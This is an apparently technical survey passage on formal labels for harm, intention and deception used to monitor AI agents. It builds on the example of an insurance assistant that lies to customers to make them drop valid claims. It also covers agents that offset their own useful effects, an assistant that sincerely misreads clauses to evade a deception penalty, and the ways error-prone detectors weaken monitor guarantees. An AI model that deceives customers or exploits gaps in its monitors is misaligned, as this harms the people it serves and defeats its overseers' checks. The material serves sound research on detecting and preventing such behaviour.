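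**Inaction throughout.** In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would carry it to where it breaks. Under some of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase is broken in the baseline. A label that counts only losses neither encourages nor prevents this. If the assistant corrects an error that would have cost a customer €400 and later reinstates it, the customer is no worse off than without the assistant, so "worse_off" stays false.

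**Inaction at this step.** This baseline, which Turner and co-authors also use, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Combined with relative reachability or attainable utility, it avoided both failures in the grid worlds. But Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car counts as harmless by comparison. Similarly, an assistant that has made a customer dependent on it can treat her badly without triggering the label, as long as doing nothing would be worse for her.

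Comparing only the next states also misses delayed effects. For example, when an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks only later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore let both branches continue without further action and compare the later states as well. In Monday's comparison, the customer's claim lapses in the branch with the assistant's message, because the assistant never follows up, while the staff pay €1,000 in the branch without it. The labeler therefore records a loss of €1,000 on Monday, even if the assistant later handles the claim perfectly. According to Flo's summary of *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), penalizing delayed effects is always desirable, but it is hard to do so without giving the agent an incentive to offset its own useful effects.

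**Default policy.** Richens and colleagues let the user choose the baseline, for example the standard treatment for a condition. For agents that act repeatedly, they suggest comparing the reward at each step with the reward a fixed default policy would have earned at that step. As written, their formula compares only immediate rewards, so it doesn't count the harm of advice that costs a customer money next month. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defines harm separately for each time step. It compares an action with an alternative that performs worse on average, and measures the share of people who would still have done better with the alternative.

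The default policy can never be harmful by this measure. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that a doctor may follow the guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. The doctor has harmed the patient, but if the guidelines are the baseline, the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the baseline here should be no treatment, since a default is only a point of comparison and needn't be morally preferable. This answers the objection, but someone then has to choose the baseline for each case, and a labeler that runs unattended needs a rule for choosing it.

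### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses a valid claim for €500, and a clerk would have made the same mistake if the assistant had not been there. The customer is no worse off than under inaction throughout, so (b) is satisfied as written. But if the insurer wants a label for "caused harm", it should not be false here, because the assistant could then refuse any claim that the staff would have mishandled without being labelled as causing harm.

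Philosophers call this preemption. The example that Beckers and colleagues discuss is Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him that would have killed him anyway. They use a different definition, in which an action a harms a person if two conditions hold:

- the utility of the actual outcome o is below a default utility d;
- a, rather than some alternative action a′, caused o rather than a better outcome o′.

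For a single action, "caused" means that replacing a with a′ gives o′ when some chosen set of other variables is held at its actual values. In the insurer's case, the clerk did not refuse the claim, because the assistant had already done so. If we keep the clerk's non-refusal fixed and remove the assistant's refusal, the customer receives €500. The assistant therefore harmed her if d is the utility of €500.

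The default utility d also distinguishes harm from a failure to benefit. Robin would be better off if Batman gave him a set of golf clubs, but Batman decides not to. Whether Batman harmed him depends on d, which is low if Robin had no reason to expect a present and high if Batman has bought him clubs every year.

A further condition covers actions that prevent something worse. Suppose a self-driving car steers into a fence, injuring its driver Bob, to avoid a collision with a stationary car that would have injured him more severely. Under the two conditions above, the car harmed Bob. But the car did not "strictly" harm him, because strict harm also requires that the alternative would not have been worse. This result depends on which actions the model includes. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he would then have steered past safely, the car did strictly harm him.

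Richens and colleagues instead handle preemption by calculating harm along selected causal paths, which here means ignoring the effect of the assistant's refusal on the clerk. They also argue that the definition by Beckers and colleagues implies harm where there is none. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

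This case has almost the same causal structure as Batman's death. The officer's inaction corresponds to the heart attack, and the sharpshooter who never fires corresponds to the cannonball. A definition that labels the heart attack "harm" and the officer's inaction "no harm" must therefore rely on something other than the causal structure. Richens and colleagues let the user choose the baseline and the causal paths, and Beckers and colleagues let the user choose the default utility and the variables. The definition from Beckers and colleagues is also hard to compute because it requires searching over sets of variables as well as alternative actions. They expect models of harm to be small enough for this not to matter, but Richens and colleagues note that this difficulty rules out even the dose-response model, where doses and outcomes are continuous.

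### Long rollouts

Errors in the environment model accumulate during a rollout. If the model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99 and never recovers from a mistake, a 10-step rollout is correct with probability 0.90 and a 100-step rollout with probability 0.37. Errors in amounts can also grow. If each step enlarges an error by 10%, a €10 error grows to about €108 after 25 steps, enough to cross a €100 threshold. The grid-world experiments don't test this, because Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to simulate inaction.

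Usually the labeler observes the actual outcome and simulates only the alternative, so any bias in the model directly biases the calculated loss. If the model overestimates by €150 what the staff would pay, the labeler marks customers who lost nothing as harmed. Simulating both branches can cancel errors that they share, but the comparison then uses a predicted outcome for the actual action instead of the observed one.

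Shorter rollouts reduce the error but miss delayed harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the k-th later step a weight proportional to γ^k. With γ = 0.9, the steps from 20 on carry only 12% of the total weight, so errors there have little effect, but so do delayed harms, such as a claim that lapses at step 30.

Once the assistant handles every case, the insurer also can't observe what the staff would do alone. Sending a random tenth of cases straight to the staff would show whether the model still predicts their average payments correctly, but not what any particular customer would have received. *Look Back* (2026) reports that agents trained with a learned counterfactual model performed as well as those trained with true counterfactuals, given the same numbers of real and simulated interactions. But training averages over many runs, so some errors can cancel out, whereas a harm label has to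 be right about one customer.

### Baselines that move during training

The false alarm about Monday's message arose because the rollout left out any follow-up by the assistant. The rollout could instead continue with the assistant's own policy, but the label would then depend on how well the assistant is currently trained.

Suppose that a different customer would get €600 by contacting the staff herself. If she relies on the assistant, it follows up with probability p and she gets €800; otherwise she gets nothing. The expected harm of Monday's message is (1 − p) × €600. With a threshold of €100, the message is harmful if p is below 5/6. When training raises p from 0.8 to 0.9, the label for the same message in the same situation changes from "harmed" to "not harmed". Labels the trainer stored earlier are then out of date, as with other labels that depend on the policy.

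Some training methods use a moving baseline deliberately. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) describes COMA, a method for training teams of agents. COMA compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of all the actions available to that agent, weighted by its current policy. This average moves with the policy, but it only helps to estimate the agent's contribution and doesn't change the team's objective, whereas a moving baseline in a harm label does change the objective.

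If the alternative branch continues with the assistant's own policy, the label can also reward incompetence, because an assistant that mishandles every later step makes the alternative worse and so reduces the measured harm of the current step. Freezing a copy of the policy for the rollouts keeps the labels stable, but they then describe what an earlier version of the assistant would have done. A fixed default, such as handing the case to the staff, avoids both problems. However, the label then compares Monday's message with what the staff would have paid, and whether the message is harmful still depends on what the assistant does on Friday.

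## Intention and deception as computable labels

Harm labels aren't enough to check requirement (c), that no customer is deceived, because the mistaken assistant and the deceiving one cost a customer the same amount. Several formal definitions of intention and deception are meant to express the difference in a form that a program can evaluate. They define "believes" and "intends" in terms of an agent's policy, its utilities and a causal model, so a labeler can apply them without deciding whether software has a mind.

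### Structural causal games

A structural causal game is a structural causal model with agents. Its graph contains chance variables, decision variables and utility variables. Each decision variable belongs to an agent, and each agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its utility variables. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before choosing. A "setting" assigns a value to every noise term and, together with one policy per agent, determines every variable in the game.

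In the burst-pipe case, a chance variable represents whether the clause covers the damage. The assistant chooses a reply, the customer observes it and decides whether to file a claim, and her decision may affect the assistant's utility. We test for intention by holding some variable at a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and comparing the assistant's options again.

### Two definitions of intention

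Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the agent's own probabilities and utilities. Let REF(a) be a reference set of alternatives to action a. The agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if there is a set O′ that contains O and meets two conditions:

- E[u(a)] ≤ E[u(a′), with O′ held at its values under a] for some a′ in REF(a);
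- no smaller subset of O′ has this property.

In other words, if the effects on O′ would happen anyway, some alternative would be at least as good as a. Suppose the deceiving assistant scores 10 points if the customer drops her claim and 1 point for an accurate reply. The false "no" scores 10, while "yes" scores 1 because she then files. If she were certain to drop her claim, "yes" would score 11, so the assistant intends to affect whether she drops it. The false reply may also lead her to leave a bad review, but reviews don't affect the assistant's score. With the review held fixed, "yes" still scores only 1, so the review is a side effect.

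The larger set O′ matters when an agent has several reasons. If Louis plants a bomb to kill two people and either death would be reason enough, he would still plant it even when one of them was bound to die anyway. He loses his reason only when both deaths are held fixed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require, for the agent to intend a particular value o, that o be possible under a and that no other possible value have higher expected utility. A surgeon whose patient dies intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death, because survival was also possible and had higher expected utility.

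The choice of reference set can change which effects count as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is taking no job, but intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) find a fault in the 2018 definition's step from variables to outcomes. In their example, a recommendation algorithm earns points when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm, but no recommendation can cause it. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when he is asleep.

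Their own definition compares whole policies and treats each setting separately. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that contains O, with a set of settings for each variable in Y, and e belongs to the sets for the variables in O.
2. For some reference policy π̂, E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with each variable in Y held at its value under π in its chosen settings].
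3. Neither Y nor any of the sets of settings can be smaller.

The third condition excludes the sleeping user, because he would "watch" whatever the algorithm recommended. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. They also prove that intention requires a path in the graph from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. This gives a labeler a quick first check, because the assistant cannot intend to influence the customer if nothing she does can affect its utility.

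### Deception in the war game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply a definition of deception that Ward had developed with other co-authors. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief is defined by behavior. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false.

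Their main example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S observes which. S defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues study, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. The payoffs for S are:

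| Policy of S | S is strong | S is weak | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with T held at "no attack" | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Let φ be "S is strong" and suppose S is weak. For the first condition, we take the honest policy as the reference. This policy is worse than always defending, but would be better if T were certain not to attack. S therefore intentionally causes T's decision not to attack. Holding this decision fixed in the weak setting is enough, so by the minimality condition S has this intention only when it is weak.

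The second condition holds because T doesn't attack, just as it wouldn't if it observed a strong opponent, whereas it would attack if it observed a weak one. T therefore believes φ, and φ is false.

The third condition, which requires only that S not believe φ, holds because S defends whatever its type. Its behavior therefore doesn't depend on φ, so by the behavioral test it has no belief about its own type, even though it observes that type. When S is strong, T's belief is true, so there is no deception.

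### The two assistants

For requirement (c), let φ be "the clause excludes burst pipes", which is false. Suppose the mistaken assistant scores points only for replies that are accurate by its own interpretation, while the deceiving assistant has the utilities given above. The customer drops her claim because of the reply and would have filed it if she had known the truth.

| Condition | Mistaken assistant | Deceiving assistant |
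|---|---|---|
| Intentionally causes her decision | no, because her decision doesn't affect its utility | yes, since 11 ≥ 10 |
| She believes φ, and φ is false | yes | yes |
| Assistant does not believe φ | no, since it would reply "yes" to a clearer clause | yes, since it would reply "no" either way |
| Label "deceived" | false | true |

The labels are correct, and G ¬deceived now distinguishes two assistants that no trace labeler could distinguish. But the definition includes some cases that we wouldn't ordinarily call deception and excludes some that we would.

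The behavioral test for belief misses some lies. Suppose a customer accepts a false reply about whether a clause covers some damage, but the damage is so small that she wouldn't file a claim even if she knew it was covered. Because the truth wouldn't change what she does, under the test she has no belief about the clause, and the reply doesn't count as deception.

The definition can also label honest persuasion as deception. Suppose a customer has read that suing an insurer always costs €5,000, which is false. The assistant has no view on legal costs and uses accurate arguments to persuade her to accept €800. She would have sued if she had known the truth. The assistant intentionally causes her decision, and she acts on a false belief that it doesn't share. All three conditions hold, even though the assistant did nothing to create the belief. We could fix this by also requiring that she would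 not have held the belief if the assistant had followed the reference policy.

### Checking for deception during training

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to build a shield for training agents that don't deceive. The shield starts with a reference policy known to be honest. Whenever training produces a better policy, a program checks all three conditions in every setting of the game and rejects the policy if it deceives in any setting. A policy that passes becomes the new reference. They compared the shield with a method that trains S as though its signal had no influence on T.

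In the war game, unrestricted training led S to deceive, while both methods produced the honest policy. In a second game, T bets on a number from 0 to 2 that only S can see. S gains when T bets correctly, but in a tenth of the games it gains more if T bets on the next number instead. S can earn points only by influencing T, so it learned nothing under the method that removes this influence, but it learned the best honest policy with the shield.

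The label in these experiments is exact because the check has the complete game and goes through every setting, so the agent has no labeling errors to exploit. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simple, with one time step and a fixed policy for T, and that an exhaustive check may be intractable for larger problems. Updating the reference policy during training also changes the standard for intention, much as a moving baseline changes the standard for harm.

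### Placing a policy between the lowest and highest probability

The utilities of a trained agent are often unknown. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure evidence of intention without them. They need a model of the environment as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and the agent's policy π. For an outcome such as "the customer drops her claim", a model checker computes the probability P_π(s) that π reaches it from state s, and the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set can achieve. The intention quotient is

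ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s)).

The denominator is called the scope of agency, σ(s). If it is zero, the agent's choices make no difference and the quotient is undefined. For a whole run, the quotient is the average of its states' quotients weighted by σ(s), and the scope of agency is the unweighted average of σ(s).

Suppose the assistant sends three messages in a conversation about a claim:

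| Message | P_min | P_π | P_max | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The quotient for the run is (0.54 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 0.90 ≈ 0.71, and the average agency is 0.30. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues draw a conclusion only when agency is at least 0.5. They then treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. This conversation supports neither conclusion because its agency is too low, and its quotient also falls between the two thresholds.

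When the evidence is insufficient, the method analyzes variants of the scenario. In the case study, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states. The original run had a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, so the method varied the road surface, the pedestrian's caution and the visibility. Over 21 runs, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the average agency to 0.50, which counts as evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. The result for a second driving policy was still undecided at 0.53 after 100 runs, and a third policy scored 0.14, which is evidence against intention.

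A high quotient is weak evidence about an agent's aims. A car that always drives as fast as it can to arrive early might also come close to the highest possible probability of a collision. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because the method has no access to the agent's beliefs. The choice of variants therefore matters a great deal. If "no" is the reply most likely to make the customer drop her claim, both assistants have a quotient of 1 for the badly drafted clause. With a clearly drafted clause, the mistaken assistant replies "yes" and its quotient falls to 0, while the deceiving assistant's stays at 1.

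*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) builds on the same two quantities to analyze intention after an accident, and places this analysis and shields in one formal framework.

### Experiments with CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues also define intention behaviorally, without using the agent's utilities or beliefs. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed, subject to the same minimality conditions as before. They prove that the two definitions agree under two assumptions: the agent's policy is optimal under every intervention, and the agent chooses π over the alternative only if π earns strictly more. The second assumption is easy to violate. A deceiving assistant that scores nothing for accuracy would be indifferent between "yes" and "no" once the customer was certain to drop her claim. If it kept replying "no",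 the behavioral test would miss its intention.

The first application uses earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on such levels ignored a coin placed directly in front of it and kept running to the end, so it had not been going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so by the definition it intended to get the coin.

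For GPT-4, Ward and colleagues added a sentence to the conversation that guarantees an outcome and compared the replies:

| Situation | Addition | Change in the reply | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who suspects a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | an ambulance is on its way | from "seek emergency help" to recommending aspirin | intended the user to seek help |
| GPT-4 has to make a user say "banana" | the user suggests a banana | stops hinting | intended "banana" |
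| Same task | the user suggests an apple | continues hinting | did not intend "apple" |
| A user wants French instructions for making the explosive C-4 translated | the user already knows how to make C-4 | from translating to refusing | intended the user to know how to make C-4 |

These are demonstrations with one reply per prompt, so they can't show how often a reply would have changed without the addition. Ward and colleagues counted a reply as changed if its meaning was different.

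The last result looks wrong, and Ward and colleagues discuss two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make them. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the result may be right. The difficulty arises because a sentence in a prompt can both fix an outcome and give the model new information, while the definition assumes an intervention that only fixes the outcome.

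### What observed behavior reveals about beliefs

An auditor may have only records of ordinary operation and no experiments. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much an auditor can infer from such records. They assume that an AI system maximizes expected utility according to its own causal model, that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the observed environment, and that the auditor can measure the utility.

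In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment 0 helps 40% of patients and treatment 1 helps 60%. A clinic wants to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. Two causal models fit all the existing data on treatments, blood pressure and recovery:

| Patients helped when blood pressure is fixed | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
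| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose treatment 1 if it had the first model and treatment 0 if it had the second. Its past behavior is the same in both cases, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which the observer can rule out at least one decision when interventions set variables to known values. Data from additional environments make the predictions tighter. If the observer knows only which variables will change, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

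Some of an AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behavior, no matter how much data an observer collects. Suppose an AI counts as intending to be fair if, in its own model, belonging to a different group would never change a person's expected utility. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behavior is compatible with this, so behavior can't prove that an AI intends to be unfair. Behavior does, however, put bounds on an AI's beliefs about how much harm it causes.

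The same difficulty affects the third condition for deception, so the auditor has to test the assistant on a clearly drafted clause. Even then, the conclusion depends on the assumption about utility. If the assistant's actual objective could be unrelated to the measured one, the auditor can't use the theorems to infer what it would choose in a new environment. This limit matters because an auditor looking for deception has good reason to suspect that the two objectives differ.

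### What each labeler needs

| Label | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Intention (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | the agent's causal models and probabilities, its utilities, a reference set of actions |
| Intention (Ward and colleagues, first definition) | the agent's causal model, its utilities, its policy, reference policies |
| Intention (behavioral definition) | a causal model of the environment, the agent's behavior in altered environments |
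| Intention quotient | a model of the environment, the policy, the outcome in question, a comparison set of policies |
| Deception | the inputs for intention, plus φ, its truth value and both agents' responses to learning whether φ is true |

All of these are system-dependent labelers. For an assistant built on a language model, the first two are the hardest to supply, because nobody can read its causal model or utilities directly. The behavioral definition is the most practical of the five, but it requires at least one extra run for each outcome an auditor wants to test.

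### Side effects, honest mistakes and misleading truths

Critics can object that the definitions of intention are too lenient about side effects. Under these definitions, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it doesn't intend the passengers' deaths, because he would plant the bomb even if they were certain to survive. The law can treat such near-certain consequences as indirectly intended. Ward and colleagues reply that they define only direct intent. An insurer that also wants to prohibit foreseen damage needs a separate label, such as one for counterfactual harm calculated with the assistant's own probabilities.

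Whether an outcome counts as a means or a side effect can also depend on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" are separate variables, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the agent intended the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the definition implies that the agent intended the death.

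Mistaken beliefs cause a different problem. Louis plans to kill his uncle and, on the way to his uncle's house, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Both definitions of intention use Louis's own beliefs, so they correctly imply that he did not kill his uncle intentionally. But for the same reason, an assistant that sincerely misreads every doubtful clause in the insurer's favor does not count as deceiving anyone. Training with a penalty for "deceived" could produce such an assistant, because misreading clauses saves as much money as lying about them and avoids the penalty.

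One remedy is to add a second label that marks inaccurate replies, whatever the assistant believes. Another is to use Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, which measures how much more likely an action made a bad outcome than an alternative would have, and assigns less blame if the alternative was burdensome. They allow the calculation to use the probabilities the agent should have had. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug is then to blame for its side effects, and an assistant that should have interpreted the clause correctly is to blame for getting it wrong.

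Misleading true statements are less of a problem for the definition of deception, because none of its conditions refers to the truth of what S says. In the war game, for example, defending misleads T although it isn't a statement. If the assistant truthfully replies that "insurers reject many claims for burst pipes" so that the customer will give up a valid claim, all three conditions can hold. The practical difficulty is that the labeler tests one proposition φ at a time, so somebody has to anticipate which false conclusion the customer will draw.

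### The step at which the label becomes true

A policy has an intention when it makes a decision, so the label "intends_drop" belongs on the step where the assistant sends its reply. The label depends only on expected utilities, so a labeler with the right inputs can compute it even before the assistant sends the reply.

The label "deceived" also depends on the customer. If the labeler waits for her to drop her insurance claim, the label may become true days after the reply, at a step in which the assistant does nothing. Marking the reply requires either a completed log, as with the label for empty promises, or a model of how she will react. The insurer could label a reply "attempt" if it is meant to influence her through a statement the assistant doesn't believe, and label the step in which she acts on that statement "deceived". The insurer can then enforce G ¬attempt by blocking a message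 before it is sent, while G(deceived → F corrected) requires a later correction in the cases that get through.

In a conversation with several replies, it is also unclear which decision the intention belongs to. Ward and colleagues define intention for a single decision, which may be the choice of an entire policy. If we apply this definition to the policy for the whole conversation, the label is true from the first step and doesn't identify the misleading message. To find that message, the labeler has to treat each reply as a separate decision and hold the rest of the policy fixed.

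The intention quotient has a value for each state, but a label based on its running average can become true and later become false. In the three-message example, the first message passes both thresholds, with a quotient of 0.90 and an agency of 0.60. After the second message, the averages fall to about 0.74 and 0.40, and the label is no longer true. If one such message is enough for a violation, a history variable has to record that the label was once true.

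## How labeling errors weaken a guarantee

An LTL monitor's verdict is guaranteed only if every label it reads is correct. Labels such as "closed" and "answered" come from the case file and are nearly always right, but labels such as "harmed" and "deceived" usually come from a trained detector or an approximate model, so some of those will be wrong. The strength of the remaining guarantee depends on how often the labeler errs and whether its errors are scattered or clustered.

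### Error rates and the union bound

A "harm" detector's true positive rate is the share of harmful steps it labels "harm", and its false positive rate is the share of harmless steps it labels "harm". Statisticians call the true positive rate sensitivity, and 1 minus the false positive rate specificity.

Let ℓ be the label trace that a perfect labeler would assign to a run of n steps, and ℓ̂ the one that the detector assigns. If the two are identical, every formula φ has the same truth value on both. The verdicts can therefore differ only in runs with at least one wrong label, which gives

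|P(ℓ ⊨ φ) − P(ℓ̂ ⊨ φ)| ≤ P(ℓ ≠ ℓ̂) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

Here εₜ is the probability that at least one proposition in φ is labeled incorrectly at step t. The second inequality is the union bound, by which the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. If φ contains five propositions and each detector errs in 0.1% of steps, εₜ can be as high as 0.5%.

The same bound holds when the agent's actions depend on the labels. If the agent runs twice with the same chance events, once with perfect labels and once with the detector's labels, the two runs are identical until the detector's first error. The probabilities that the two runs truly satisfy φ therefore differ by at most the probability that the detector makes any error.

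The bound becomes useless in long runs. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the sum reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, and the bound then rules nothing out, because any two probabilities differ by at most 1. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep the sum at 1% over the same run, the detector's error rate must be no more than one in 100,000 steps. An engineer would need about 300,000 independent test steps without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

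The error rate per step also says little about how many runs contain an error:

| How a 0.1% error rate is distributed over runs of 1,000 steps | Runs with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| every label is wrong in one run out of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| errors are independent | 63% |
| every run has exactly one wrong label, at a random step | 100% |

If false positives occur independently at a constant rate, an infinite run is certain to contain some. G ¬harm then fails on the labels of an assistant that never harms anyone, and F corrected holds on the labels of one that never corrects anything. A guarantee therefore needs a time limit, or error rates that shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small.

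### Which errors change the verdict

In a run without harm, any detector error is a false positive, and a single false positive makes the verdict on G ¬harm "violated" when the property actually holds. Some other errors don't change the verdict. If the assistant harms two customers and the detector misses one of them, the verdict is still "violated", which is correct.

For G(deceived → F corrected), one false "corrected" at the end of a run satisfies the formula for every earlier deception. A false "deceived" has no effect if a correction follows. In the reward machine for complaints, one false "closed" while a complaint is open moves the machine permanently to the "failed" state. An error in the counter for the reporting deadline lasts only until the next report resets it, unless the deadline has already passed.

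An engineer can therefore get a tighter bound by counting only missed harmful steps and ignoring false positives. The probability that a run contains harm and the detector reports none is at most the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the step is harmful and the detector misses it. If harm occurs in 1 step in 10,000 and the detector misses 1% of harmful steps, the sum over 1,000 steps is 0.1%.

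### When harm is rare

This looks like a strong guarantee, but the false positives make it hard to use. Suppose the detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million steps, 100 are harmful and the detector finds 99 of them. It also raises an alarm in 1% of the 999,900 harmless steps, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula, where b is the share of steps that are harmful:

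P(harm | alarm) = TPR · b / (TPR · b + FPR · (1 − b)).

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of all alarms to be correct. The insurer could trust a run with no alarms, but at the 1% rate, and with independent steps, only about 1 in 25,000 runs of 1,000 steps would produce none.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) defines precision as TPR / (TPR + FPR), which is the share of alarms that are correct when positive and negative cases are equally common. By that definition, the harm detector has a precision of 99%.

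*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives a less extreme case. A robot moves on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine, and its coffee sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. When the sensor detects coffee, there is only a 65% chance that the robot is at a coffee machine.

Such a detector is still useful as a filter. The insurer's staff would have to review about 1% of all steps. If they judged every alarm correctly, the only remaining errors would be misses, about one per million steps, and the union bound for a 1,000-step run would fall to 0.1%. This is optimistic for deception, because a reviewer who reads only the transcript can't tell the mistaken assistant from the deceiving one either.

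### Digging repeatedly at one cell

Errors are often linked, because a detector tends to make the same mistake in the same situation. Li and colleagues illustrate this with their mining robot, which has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot doesn't know the state of its reward machine, so it keeps a belief, a probability for each state. One way to update the belief is

ũₜ(u) = Σ ũₜ₋₁(u′) · M(hₜ)(σ),

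where M(hₜ)(σ) is the probability that the robot's model assigns to the label set σ given the history hₜ. The sum runs over all machine states u′ and label sets σ that lead to state u.

If the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to gold in some cell, its belief that it has gold is 30% after one dig there, 51% after two, and 1 − 0.7^k after k digs, which reaches 97% at k = 10. But the cell yields either gold every time or no gold at all, so the correct probability stays at 30%. Robots trained with this update dug repeatedly at the same cells before going to the depot.

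The insurer could have the same problem. If a detector gives a standard sentence a 0.3 probability of being deceptive, and the assistant sends that sentence ten times in one conversation, the formula gives a 97% probability that the customer was deceived, even though repeating the sentence adds no evidence about whether it is deceptive.

Li and colleagues call this method independent belief updating (IBU) and compare it with two others. "Naive" rounds every label to true or false and feeds the result to the machine. Temporal dependency modeling (TDM) uses a model that predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that ten digs in one cell are no better than one.

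A method is consistent if, with some ideal model, it would assign the correct probability to every machine state after every history. Only TDM is consistent when the agent can't observe the full state of its environment. If the agent can observe the full state, all three methods are consistent, because an ideal model would give the correct labels with certainty.

Naive fails because it can't represent a probability of one half, and IBU fails because it can't retract a belief. In the counterexample, a hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes, and the reward machine advances if the state is 0. The first observation reveals nothing, so the belief that the machine has advanced should be 50%. The next observation reveals that the hidden state is 1, so the belief should fall to zero. But the machine has no transition back, so under IBU the belief can never fall below 50%.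 Similarly, a letter that arrives on Friday and proves Monday's reply accurate couldn't lower the belief that the machine is in "failed".

### Results for the three methods

Li and colleagues trained agents in four simulated environments. In Traffic Light, an agent has to fetch a package without running a red light, but its camera only faces forward. In Kitchen, an agent has to make sure three chores are done before it leaves a house, but it can't see the kitchen from the entrance. In Colour Matching, a robot car has to touch a pillar of a named color.

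| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly at the same cells | digs at several cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | stays outside the kitchen | does the chores |
| Colour Matching | solves the task | solves the task | solves the task |

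An agent that reverses through the intersection can't see the light. The light is red less than half the time, so Naive always rounds "ran a red light" to false. If the light were red a third of the time and the crossings were independent, there would be a 98% chance of at least one violation in ten crossings, but Naive would record none.

In Kitchen, each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3. IBU treats every step outside as a new chance that the chore has been done, so its belief that it has been done rises as 1 − (2/3)^t, and the agent learns to wander around outside until the kitchen seems clean. This formula would be about right for something that keeps changing, like a traffic light, but the kitchen stays the same while the agent is outside. Naive succeeds here partly by luck, because it rounds 1/3 down to "not done" and the agent therefore goes in and finds out.

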